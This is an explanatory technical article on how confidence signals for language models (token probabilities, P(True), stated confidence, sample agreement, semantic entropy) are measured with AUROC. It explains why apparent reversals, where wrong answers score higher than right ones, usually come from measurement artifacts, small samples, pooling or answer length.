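# Why language models' confidence signals sometimes rank wrong answers above right ones

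## Confidence signals and how their direction is measured

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text is equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong, so developers need a separate measure of how likely it is to be correct. A *confidence signal* is any number computed from the model or its outputs that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. With a good signal, a program can show some answers to the user immediately and send the doubtful ones to a person.

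Most signals rank right answers above wrong ones to some degree. In a few documented cases, called *reversals* here, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones, so trusting the signal is worse than picking at random. Overconfidence is a different and far more common problem. An overconfident model reports too much confidence, but its right answers may still score above its wrong ones.

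### Where the numbers come from

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" in its prompts. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, Thomas Jefferson, in two tokens, with probability 0.8 for "Thomas" and then 0.9 for "Jefferson" (invented figures).

The cheapest signals use these token probabilities directly. *Sequence probability* is the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer. For a question x and an answer y of n tokens:

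P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Every further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score low whatever their merits. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P(y | x)^(1/n), which is about 0.85 in the example. *Perplexity* is the inverse of that mean:

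perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/n) ≈ 1.18

Low perplexity counts as high confidence. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is often a single letter, and the signal is then the probability of that answer token, p(letter | question and options).

Another approach is to have the model evaluate its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and looked at the probability of each option. The result is *P(True)*:

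P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer, "Is the proposed answer true or false?")

P(True) requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer, but *stated confidence* requires only the model's text. The model writes a number from 0 to 100, such as "85", and the signal is c = 85/100 = 0.85. If the model writes words instead, they have to be converted to numbers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses a fixed table to convert five labels, ranging from "certain" to "no idea".

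Sampling methods put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compare the results. One of the prompts that Kadavath and colleagues wrote lists five such samples for the presidents question: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. *Agreement* is the share of samples that give the same final answer:

agreement = (number of samples that match the answer) / (number of samples)

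For Jefferson this is 2/5, or 0.4. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers into one group when each implies the other, so that "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" count together. They then computed

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

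where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in a group or, in a simpler version, the group's share of the samples. The five samples above have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.33. Five identical answers would give 0, and five different ones 1.61. Low entropy counts as high confidence.

Semantic entropy has one value per question, so it stays at 1.33 whether the model finally answers "Jefferson" or "Monroe", while agreement is 0.4 for "Jefferson" and 0.2 for "Monroe". Higher entropy or perplexity means lower confidence, unlike the other signals, so an analyst has to flip the sign of these two before comparing them with the rest. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) handles this by reporting every measure as uncertainty and negating the two that a standard software package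 supplies as confidence.

### Measuring direction by counting pairs

These signals live on different scales, so a common test has to look only at the order in which they put the answers. The standard measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula, where C⁺ is the confidence of a random correct answer and C⁻ that of a random wrong one:

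AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three correct answers have confidence 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and its two wrong answers have 0.95 and 0.65. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs.

| Correct answer | Against the wrong answer at 0.95 | Against the wrong answer at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | wrong order | right order |
| 0.70 | wrong order | right order |
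| 0.60 | wrong order | wrong order |

Two pairs of six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.33.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The program accepts every answer with confidence at or above a threshold, and the curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.95, the program accepts half of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. At 0.70, it accepts two thirds of the correct answers and still half of the wrong ones, and at 0.65 it accepts every wrong answer. The area under this curve is one third, the same figure as before.

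An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calls values below 0.5 "antipredictive" or "inverted". Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, propose a verbal scale on which 0.50 to 0.65 is weak, 0.75 to 0.85 is substantial, and anything at or below 0.50 is "abysmal". "Abysmal" therefore covers both a signal at 0.5, which carries no usable ranking, and a signal at 0.33, which carries a usable ranking with the wrong sign. An analyst who knew about the reversal could reverse the scores of the second signal and get an AUROC of 0.67.

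A reversal, then, is an AUROC reliably below 0.5, because a small sample can fall below 0.5 by chance. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, three correct and two wrong answers would still produce an AUROC of 0.33 or lower four times in ten.

### Ranking and calibration are separate properties

How well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones is its *discrimination*. *Calibration* asks instead whether the numbers mean what they say: of all the answers given 80% confidence, are 80% correct? Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the condition as

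P(correct | C = c) = c, for every confidence level c

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. Researchers group the answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, so their AUROC is exactly 0.5. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the opposite, a score that is always slightly above 0.5 for positive cases and slightly below it for negative ones. This score ranks the cases perfectly but is useless as a probability.

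In the worked example, the model is overconfident as well as reversed. Its average confidence across the five answers is 0.76, but only 60% of them are correct. A standard correction for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which converts a probability to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts back. With T = 2, the correct answers move to 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55, and the wrong ones to 0.81 and 0.58. The average falls to 0.66, much closer to the true accuracy. But the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.33.

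A strictly increasing rescaling of a confidence score cannot change which of two answers scores higher. Temperature scaling is one such rescaling, so it cannot correct a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general result as a proposition and concludes that calibration is the fixable part of a probability and discrimination is the hard part.

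As a minor exception, temperature can change how questions rank by confidence when a model chooses among three or more options, because it acts on the whole set of option probabilities. For example, one question might have options at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another might have options at 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A temperature of 0.5 changes the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question now ranks above the first. Such changes can raise or lower AUROC, and nothing in the method favors ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

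Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, merges neighbouring confidence levels whenever the higher level has the lower accuracy. If the signal is fully reversed, it merges all the levels into a single value, which no longer ranks the answers at all.

Perfect calibration rules out a reversal. Gneiting and Vogel proved that the ROC curve is concave exactly when the probability of being correct never falls as the score rises. A calibrated signal meets that condition by definition. A concave curve from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner cannot dip below the diagonal, so the area under it, the AUROC, is at least 0.5.

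The guarantee covers only the population on which the signal is calibrated. For example, a model might give 200 answers, 100 at confidence 0.9 with 90 correct and 100 at 0.6 with 60 correct. Calibration is then perfect and the AUROC is 0.70. But 40 of these answers could concern medieval history, with 10 of 20 correct at confidence 0.9 and 14 of 20 correct at 0.6. The AUROC for that subject would be 0.40. The signal would be reversed for someone who uses the model only for medieval history, and the overall figures would not show this.

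Real models show at least a mild form of this unevenness. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collects answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One model has an AUROC of .712 overall, but .889 on applied subjects and .485 on natural science. The natural science score is at chance level rather than reversed, but this weakness can't be seen from the overall score.

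A badly calibrated signal is not necessarily reversed, and a well-calibrated one may still rank answers poorly. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found little correlation between calibration error and AUROC. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on the same 842 questions, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. After recalibration, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. Agreement scored twice as high on resolution, which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the average.

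Stated confidence is often miscalibrated, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values, but both may still rank answers sensibly. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses AUROC to compare them.

### What is normal

The classic evidence that models can largely tell which of their answers are right comes from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only on next-token prediction, on trivia, missing words, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost every case. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5, but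 it still separated correct answers from wrong ones.

They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The largest model, trained only on trivia, reached an AUROC of .864 on new trivia questions. On other kinds of task, its AUROC ranged from .606 for filling in missing words to .928 for arithmetic. These values are all above .5, so the model still tended to give higher confidence to questions it answered correctly, though the separation was weaker on some tasks.

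Contrary to the trend in their other results, the entropy of repeated samples became a worse guide to success on programming problems as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems, often with many different correct programs, which made them look uncertain. A signal that counts variety as uncertainty gives low confidence when a model has several correct answers.

Those models are now old and small. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two recent ones, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They checked every apparent error by hand, corrected seven gradings in which the benchmark had marked a right answer wrong, and dropped one disputed question. On the remaining 99 questions they found these AUROCs:

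| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | .956 | .937 |
| P(True), written as a number in a second call | .920 | .959 |
| Agreement with three further samples | .765 | .790 |

Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so their "P(True)" is a confidence that the model states after seeing its answer. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, which is too few to show which signal is best, though all six values in the table are well above 0.5.

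DeepSeek's P(True) also shows that calibration has little to do with direction. It was underconfident, averaging .776 while the model got 91% of the questions right, but it still ranked the answers very well. Rewording the confidence question shifted the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. The largest resulting drop in AUROC was Sonnet's, from .959 to .909.

Agreement performed worst for both models, partly because the models repeated some errors in every sample. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight matched all three further samples.

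Short trivia questions may make the signals look more reliable than they are. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full-sentence answers from chat and instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, across 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy averaged .790, P(True) .698, and entropy computed from sequence probabilities without grouping answers by meaning .691, so the token probabilities of chat models still carried information about correctness. The signals can be more weakly related to correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found modest positive rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True).

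Weak confidence signals usually fall towards chance rather than reversing. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) reports an average AUROC of .607 for stated confidence across many combinations of model and benchmark, with a range from .43 to .89. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on over nine tenths of the questions. Such closely grouped scores produce ties or near-ties, and each tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair, which pulls the AUROC towards .5 whether it would otherwise be higher or lower. Qwen1.5-7B, an older chat model, used at most six distinct confidence values and had an average AUROC of .501.

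The result that looks most like widespread reversal comes from Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*. They tested 13 mostly small models on four benchmarks, and in 21 of the 52 pairings the average confidence was higher on wrong responses than on right ones. In their unusual setup, each model chose between two of its own solutions, and "right" meant that the choice matched the majority of three other language models acting as judges. The average gap in confidence over all 17,420 predictions was only 0.005. A gap that small suggests that the signals barely discriminate between right and wrong responses, and such signals would be expected to show higher confidence on wrong responses in many pairings.

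An AUROC of .43 or lower is therefore unusual and needs an explanation, and the first thing to check is the measurement itself.

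## Reversals that come from the measurement

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, reported an AUROC of .031 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a complete reversal. Each of 20 models answered 524 questions and, after every answer, said whether it wanted to keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on being correct. R1's accuracy was 85% overall, but only 11% on the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence.

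The reversal came from an error in the test program, and Cacioli withdrew the finding in the November 2026 version of *Screen Before You Interpret*. R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in the part of the test that asked for free-text answers. The program logged these declines with its default values, "keep" and "bet", and the grader counted them as wrong answers. R1 therefore appeared to have made 71 errors at maximum confidence, but it had made only six errors on questions it answered. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* has also withdrawn its description of R1 as inverted. When R1 stated its confidence as a number on multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was .769.

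Low default values can also cause a reversal. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), parsing failed on 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. Cacioli treated these values as missing. If a program had instead recorded them as a confidence of 0, and all the other answers had the same high confidence, the AUROC would have been 0.46, only because parsing failed more often on right answers. Analysts should therefore remove every value that the model did not produce and report how many there were.

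With the declines removed, R1's AUROC on the keep-and-bet test was still only .319. R1 bet on five of its six errors but on only 39% of its right answers. However, six errors are too few to establish a reversal.

### Too few errors

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, note that AUROC is closely related to the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard test of whether one group tends to score higher than another. The U statistic counts the pairs in the right order, so dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUROC. If confidence is unrelated to correctness and no scores are tied, the AUROC averages 0.5 over repeated tests, with variance

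Var(AUROC) = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂)

where n₁ is the number of right answers and n₂ the number of wrong ones. For 190 right and 10 wrong answers, this is 201/22,800, or about 0.0088. The standard error is the square root, about 0.09. An AUROC of 0.40 is then only about one standard error below 0.5, which is well within the range of chance.

The table shows how far the AUROC can fall by chance when a model gives 190 right answers. A useless signal's AUROC falls below the limit in the last column about one time in forty.

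| Wrong answers | Standard error | Lower limit of the chance range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 10 wrong answers and 19,990 right ones, it is still 0.09, so a bigger test helps only if it produces more wrong answers. For R1, with 446 right answers and 6 wrong ones, the formula gives a standard error of 0.12, or 0.10 after correcting for ties. R1's AUROC of 0.319 is less than two standard errors below 0.5.

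Having too few wrong answers becomes a bigger problem as models improve. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports no AUROC when a model has fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones. On one of its two question sets, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors to be assessed. Five is a low minimum, since a useless signal can easily get an AUROC of 0.25 by chance with five errors.

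The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If an analyst samples 20 answers to each question and gets 200 wrong answers from 10 questions, they provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of 10 independent errors than 200. The usual solution is to resample whole questions when estimating the uncertainty.

Testing many signals can also produce reversals by chance. If the signals were useless in all 110 combinations of model and benchmark, two or three would still fall below the lower limit. A reversal found by searching through many results therefore needs a second test on new questions. Verdicts about confidence signals often change with the choice of questions. When *Screen Before You Interpret* repeated its screening on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

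### Flipped signs and tied scores

Flipping the sign of a confidence score turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28. The mistake is easy to make because researchers use two conventions. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* uses the usual definition, which measures how often a correct answer gets higher *confidence* than a wrong one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a wrong answer gets higher *uncertainty* than a correct one. The two give the same number because both the score and the label are reversed. Reversing only one gives one minus the true AUROC.

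Descriptions in papers can also be ambiguous. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes its measure as the probability that a correct sample ranks above an incorrect one "in terms of the uncertainty score". Read literally, a high value would mean a reversal, but in the paper's formula a high value has its usual meaning. The simplest check is to print a few answers with their scores and see whether a score that should mean "confident" belongs to a confident answer. A strong reversal of similar size for every model and benchmark is also a reason to suspect the code.

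When most scores are tied, a few answers can also push the AUROC below 0.5. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation*, Cacioli asked seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions. On average, they stated a confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of their answers. Their AUROCs ranged from .527 to .683, and these values depended on the few answers with lower confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, all with a confidence of 95% except for four right answers at 90%. The AUROC is 0.48, but it would be 0.5 if those four answers were also at 95%.

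Stated confidence produces exact ties, which keep the AUROC close to 0.5, but token probabilities have many decimal places and almost never tie. If every right answer has a probability of 0.9990 and every wrong answer 0.9991, the AUROC is 0, although no one would treat these answers differently. Differences this small can come from the form of the text. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reasoning models give digits, symbols and punctuation higher certainty on average than ordinary words, and give the later pieces of a split word higher certainty than the first. If the wrong answers contain more digits, that alone could rank them above the right ones. Rounding the scores to a precision that matters in practice and recomputing the AUROC shows whether the reversal depends on such small differences.

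### Mixing different kinds of question

A signal can rank answers perfectly within every domain and still look reversed when an analyst combines the domains. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in domain A and 100 in domain B. In domain A, 90 right answers have confidence 0.70 and 10 wrong ones have 0.60. In domain B, 40 right answers have 0.95 and 60 wrong ones have 0.90. The AUROC is 1.0 within each domain. Combining them gives 130 right and 70 wrong answers, or 9,100 pairs:

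| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0.70 | A, at 0.60 | 900 | right |
| B, at 0.95 | B, at 0.90 | 2,400 | right |
| B, at 0.95 | A, at 0.60 | 400 | right |
| A, at 0.70 | B, at 0.90 | 5,400 | wrong |

Only 3,700 pairs are in the right order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.41. The model is more confident in domain B, where it is less accurate, and most pairs cross domains.

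Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example, λ is 3,300/9,100, or 0.36. The AUROC is 1.0 for pairs within a domain and 400/5,800, or 0.07, for pairs between domains. Weighting these by λ and 1 − λ again gives an overall AUROC of 0.41.

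The pooled figure matters to anyone who uses one threshold for both domains. A program that accepts answers at 0.90 or above would accept only answers from domain B, and 40% of them would be correct, compared with 65% of all 200 answers. Using a separate threshold for each domain would solve this, but reversing the scores would ruin the perfect ranking within each domain.

The result also depends on how many questions come from each domain. If domain B had 10 questions instead of 100, with the same accuracy, the pooled AUROC would be 0.64. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B across four benchmarks. Some methods that beat a rival on every benchmark had a lower pooled AUROC than that rival when the mix of benchmarks changed. In one case, shifting about 13% of the mix was enough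 to put the better method a full AUROC point behind. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline figure. It compares the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Pooling responses from different questions can also make a signal look good when it can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, no better than chance. Bulut found the same pattern in real data. A classifier that predicted success from a model's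 internal state after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

Some scores rank wrong answers above right ones within a problem purely because of how they are calculated. For example, each attempt can be scored by the success rate of the model's *other* attempts at the same problem, as an estimate of how easy the problem is for the model. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, each successful attempt scores 5/9, because its own success is excluded, and each failed attempt scores 6/9. Every failed attempt then ranks above every successful one, so the AUROC within the problem is 0.

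Results can depend heavily on what the analyst holds fixed, as a study of coding agents shows. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 programming tasks. They first compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful runs, and the failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. If shorter runs were treated as more confident, the AUROC would range from about 0.59 to 0.78.

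They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. This time successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks. Both results can hold because every agent takes more steps on harder tasks, where it also fails more often, but on a given task the agents that succeed tend to take more steps.

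A company that runs one agent on many tasks could therefore treat a long run as a warning sign. If it runs several agents on one task and has to pick a result, favoring shorter runs would tend to make it pick a wrong one. Neither comparison shows whether an agent would do better on a given task by working longer, because each agent attempted each task only once.

### Wrong labels

AUROC also depends on whoever decides which answers are correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues worked out what happens when a grader mislabels answers at random with probability p:

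AUROC(measured) = AUROC(true) · (1 − 2p) + p

The formula applies to a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 10% of the labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and one of 0.30 becomes 0.34. Random errors pull the value towards 0.5, which can hide a reversal. They push it past 0.5, creating a reversal, only when more than half of the labels are wrong or by chance in a small sample.

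Mislabeling pulls AUROC toward 0.5 much more strongly when errors are rare. With 190 right and 10 wrong answers, the same 10% rate of mislabeling results in about 28 answers being marked wrong, of which only about 9 are real errors. An AUROC of 0.80 then falls to about 0.59.

A grader can create a reversal if its mistakes depend on the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers at 0.90, 30 right answers at 0.95 and 20 wrong ones at 0.60, so the true AUROC is 1. The grader marks the 30 most confident answers wrong because it doesn't recognize their notation. Each of the 50 remaining right answers then ranks above 20 of the answers marked wrong and below the other 30, and the AUROC falls to 0.40. A grader that accepts confident but wrong answers raises the AUROC instead and can hide a real reversal.

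The free-text part of the test in *Screen Before You Interpret* used a grader that compared strings of characters, so it rejected "(1+√5)/2" because the answer key said "golden ratio". Of the 168 errors it recorded, 83 were correct answers. The models had chosen to keep 80 of those 83, which therefore counted as confident errors. The grader also accepted some wrong answers, such as 2.7141 for the constant e, which is about 2.7183.

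More sophisticated graders also disagree with each other. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared text-overlap measures with language models acting as judges. By choosing the most favorable grader, they could raise the share of datasets on which perplexity ranked among the top three methods from 12.5% to 44.4%. When a single model judged the answers, a method's score varied across judges with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging over four judges roughly halved this. Among the overlap measures, standard ROUGE-2 gives zero to any answer shorter than two words, and standard BLEU to any answer shorter than four, so both fail a correct one-word answer. Grading errors that depend on length can especially distort results for confidence signals that also depend on length.

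Even an accurate answer key doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, and lucky guesses marked correct lower the AUROC that any signal can reach. When a reported reversal is based on a few dozen errors, a researcher can check them all by hand and should start with the confident ones, because they contribute most to the reversal.

### Many confident errors are not a reversal

Language models often make errors with high confidence, and papers about these errors can sound like reports of a reversal. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied "CHOKE", short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". They chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time they asked directly. They then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model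 now answered wrongly.

An error counted as "certain" if the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The threshold was set separately for each of three measures, which were the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with a wider range of everyday prompts and found 9% to 43%, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

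These errors do not seem to be random. In the CHOKE study, the errors that Llama-3.1-8B made with high certainty on TriviaQA overlapped by 27% between two settings. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

But in both studies, certainty was higher overall for right answers than for wrong ones, and this held at every threshold in the graphs. The ROC curve therefore stays above the diagonal, which rules out a reversal in those comparisons.

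Most of a weak model's confident answers can be wrong without any reversal. Suppose a model gives 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones, and its confidence is above the threshold for 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The model then has 210 confident right answers and 280 confident wrong ones. Its confident answers are correct 43% of the time, compared with 18% for the rest. Used as a yes-or-no signal, this confidence has an AUROC of 0.65.

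Selecting which errors to count can make such a result look like a reversal. If an analyst compares all the right answers with only the highly certain errors, or only the errors that the model repeats in every sample, the AUROC may well fall below 0.5, because the analyst has left out the errors that the signal ranked correctly.

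## Token probability and the length of the answer

If an AUROC stays below 0.5 after these checks, the signal itself must be the cause. The clearest examples are sequence probability and perplexity, which require the least compute. Both depend on token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token is to come next in the text. These estimates measure how predictable the wording is, which is affected by whether the answer is true, but also by its phrasing, fluency and length.

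The same answer can be worded in several ways, and a model splits its probability among them. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on answers that name Thomas Jefferson, divided among "Thomas Jefferson" (0.45), "It was Thomas Jefferson" (0.25) and "Jefferson" (0.20). On another question it puts 60% on its preferred answer, which has one natural wording. The highest sequence probabilities are 0.45 and 0.60, so the answer with less total probability ranks higher. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning.

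Fluency affects token probability because much of any sentence is easy to predict. Articles, punctuation and the last pieces of long names have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the claim is true. A popular misconception can also be more predictable than the correct answer because more people have written it.

Length is easier to measure than either, and the two standard signals handle it in opposite ways.

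### Two answers of different length

Suppose a model gives a correct answer of three tokens, each with probability 0.8. On another question, it gives a wrong answer of 20 tokens. Three of these carry the content and have probability 0.5 each, and the other 17 are filler with probability 0.99 each.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 at 0.8 | 3 at 0.5 and 17 at 0.99 |
| Sequence probability | 0.51 | 0.11 |
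| Per-token average (geometric mean) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity | 1.25 | 1.12 |

Sequence probability ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, but the per-token average reverses that order. The filler supplies 17 of the 20 terms in the average, even though it doesn't affect whether the answer is true. Even seven filler tokens would put the wrong answer ahead.

Sequence probability fails in the opposite case, where the correct answer is the longer one. If the correct answer adds 40 connecting tokens, each with probability 0.95, to its three content tokens, its sequence probability drops to 0.07. A wrong answer of three tokens at 0.5 each has a sequence probability of 0.13 and ranks above it. The per-token average ranks them correctly, with 0.94 for the correct answer and 0.50 for the wrong one.

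Sequence probability is therefore more likely to rank wrong answers above right ones when correct answers tend to be longer, and perplexity is more likely to do so when wrong answers tend to be longer. Whether the AUROC falls below 0.5 also depends on how well the token probabilities otherwise distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### How closely the signals follow length

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured these effects on real outputs in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of similar size on translation into English (eight datasets), one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For 2,000 examples from each dataset, they fitted a straight line to uncertainty as a function of output length. A positive slope means longer outputs look more uncertain.

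They also tested *mean token entropy*. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that the model chose, whereas this signal uses the whole distribution over possible next tokens. It takes the entropy of that distribution at each position and averages over the L positions:

mean token entropy = (1/L) Σ H(next token at position l)

The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B in normalised units, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute values. The last column shows how output quality changed with length, measured by an automatic score for translation (COMET) and summaries (AlignScore), and by accuracy for mathematics.

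| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, range over 8 datasets | +0.33 to +0.52 | −0.09 to −0.01 | −0.14 to −0.08 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
| Summaries (XSum) | +0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 | +0.06 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

Uncertainty measured by sequence probability rises with answer length on every dataset. Perplexity and mean token entropy both divide by length to remove its influence, yet uncertainty measured by either one falls as answers get longer. One plausible reason is that a longer text gives the model more context, which makes later tokens easier to predict. Filler, as in the example above, would have the same effect.

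In the mathematics row, longer solutions were less often correct, perhaps because harder problems need more steps. Confidence based on sequence probability falls as solutions get longer, which matches the drop in accuracy, while confidence based on perplexity rises. Longer summaries were slightly better, so on that task confidence based on perplexity moves in the right direction and confidence based on sequence probability does not.

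Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction that uses the same straight line. They fit the line on a training set, which gives the uncertainty to be expected at each length, and then subtract that expected value:

û(y) = α·|y| + β

corrected uncertainty = u(y) − û(y)

Here u(y) is the original uncertainty of output y and |y| is its length in tokens. The residual shows whether the output is more or less uncertain than others of the same length. Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.35 for outputs of 50 tokens and 0.20 for outputs of 200 tokens. A 50-token output with an uncertainty of 0.30 has a residual of −0.05, and a 200-token output with an uncertainty of 0.25 has a residual of +0.05. The longer output is therefore more uncertain for its length, even though its original uncertainty is lower.

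This version needs no correct answers to train on, but it removes all of the linear trend with length, including any part that reflects real quality. Where quality depends on length, the researchers therefore fit a second line, q̂(y), to the quality scores and subtract that as well:

corrected uncertainty = u(y) − û(y) − q̂(y)

On mathematics problems, q̂ falls as solutions get longer, so subtracting it makes long solutions score as more uncertain again. Fitting this line requires a set of graded examples.

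The researchers measured the benefit with the *prediction–rejection ratio*. A program rejects the most uncertain outputs first, and the ratio shows how much the quality of the remaining outputs improves. A perfect ranking scores 1, random rejection scores 0, and a negative value is worse than random. These are the average gains from the correction:

| Signal | Translation (COMET) | Translation (MetricX) | Summaries | Mathematics |
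|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

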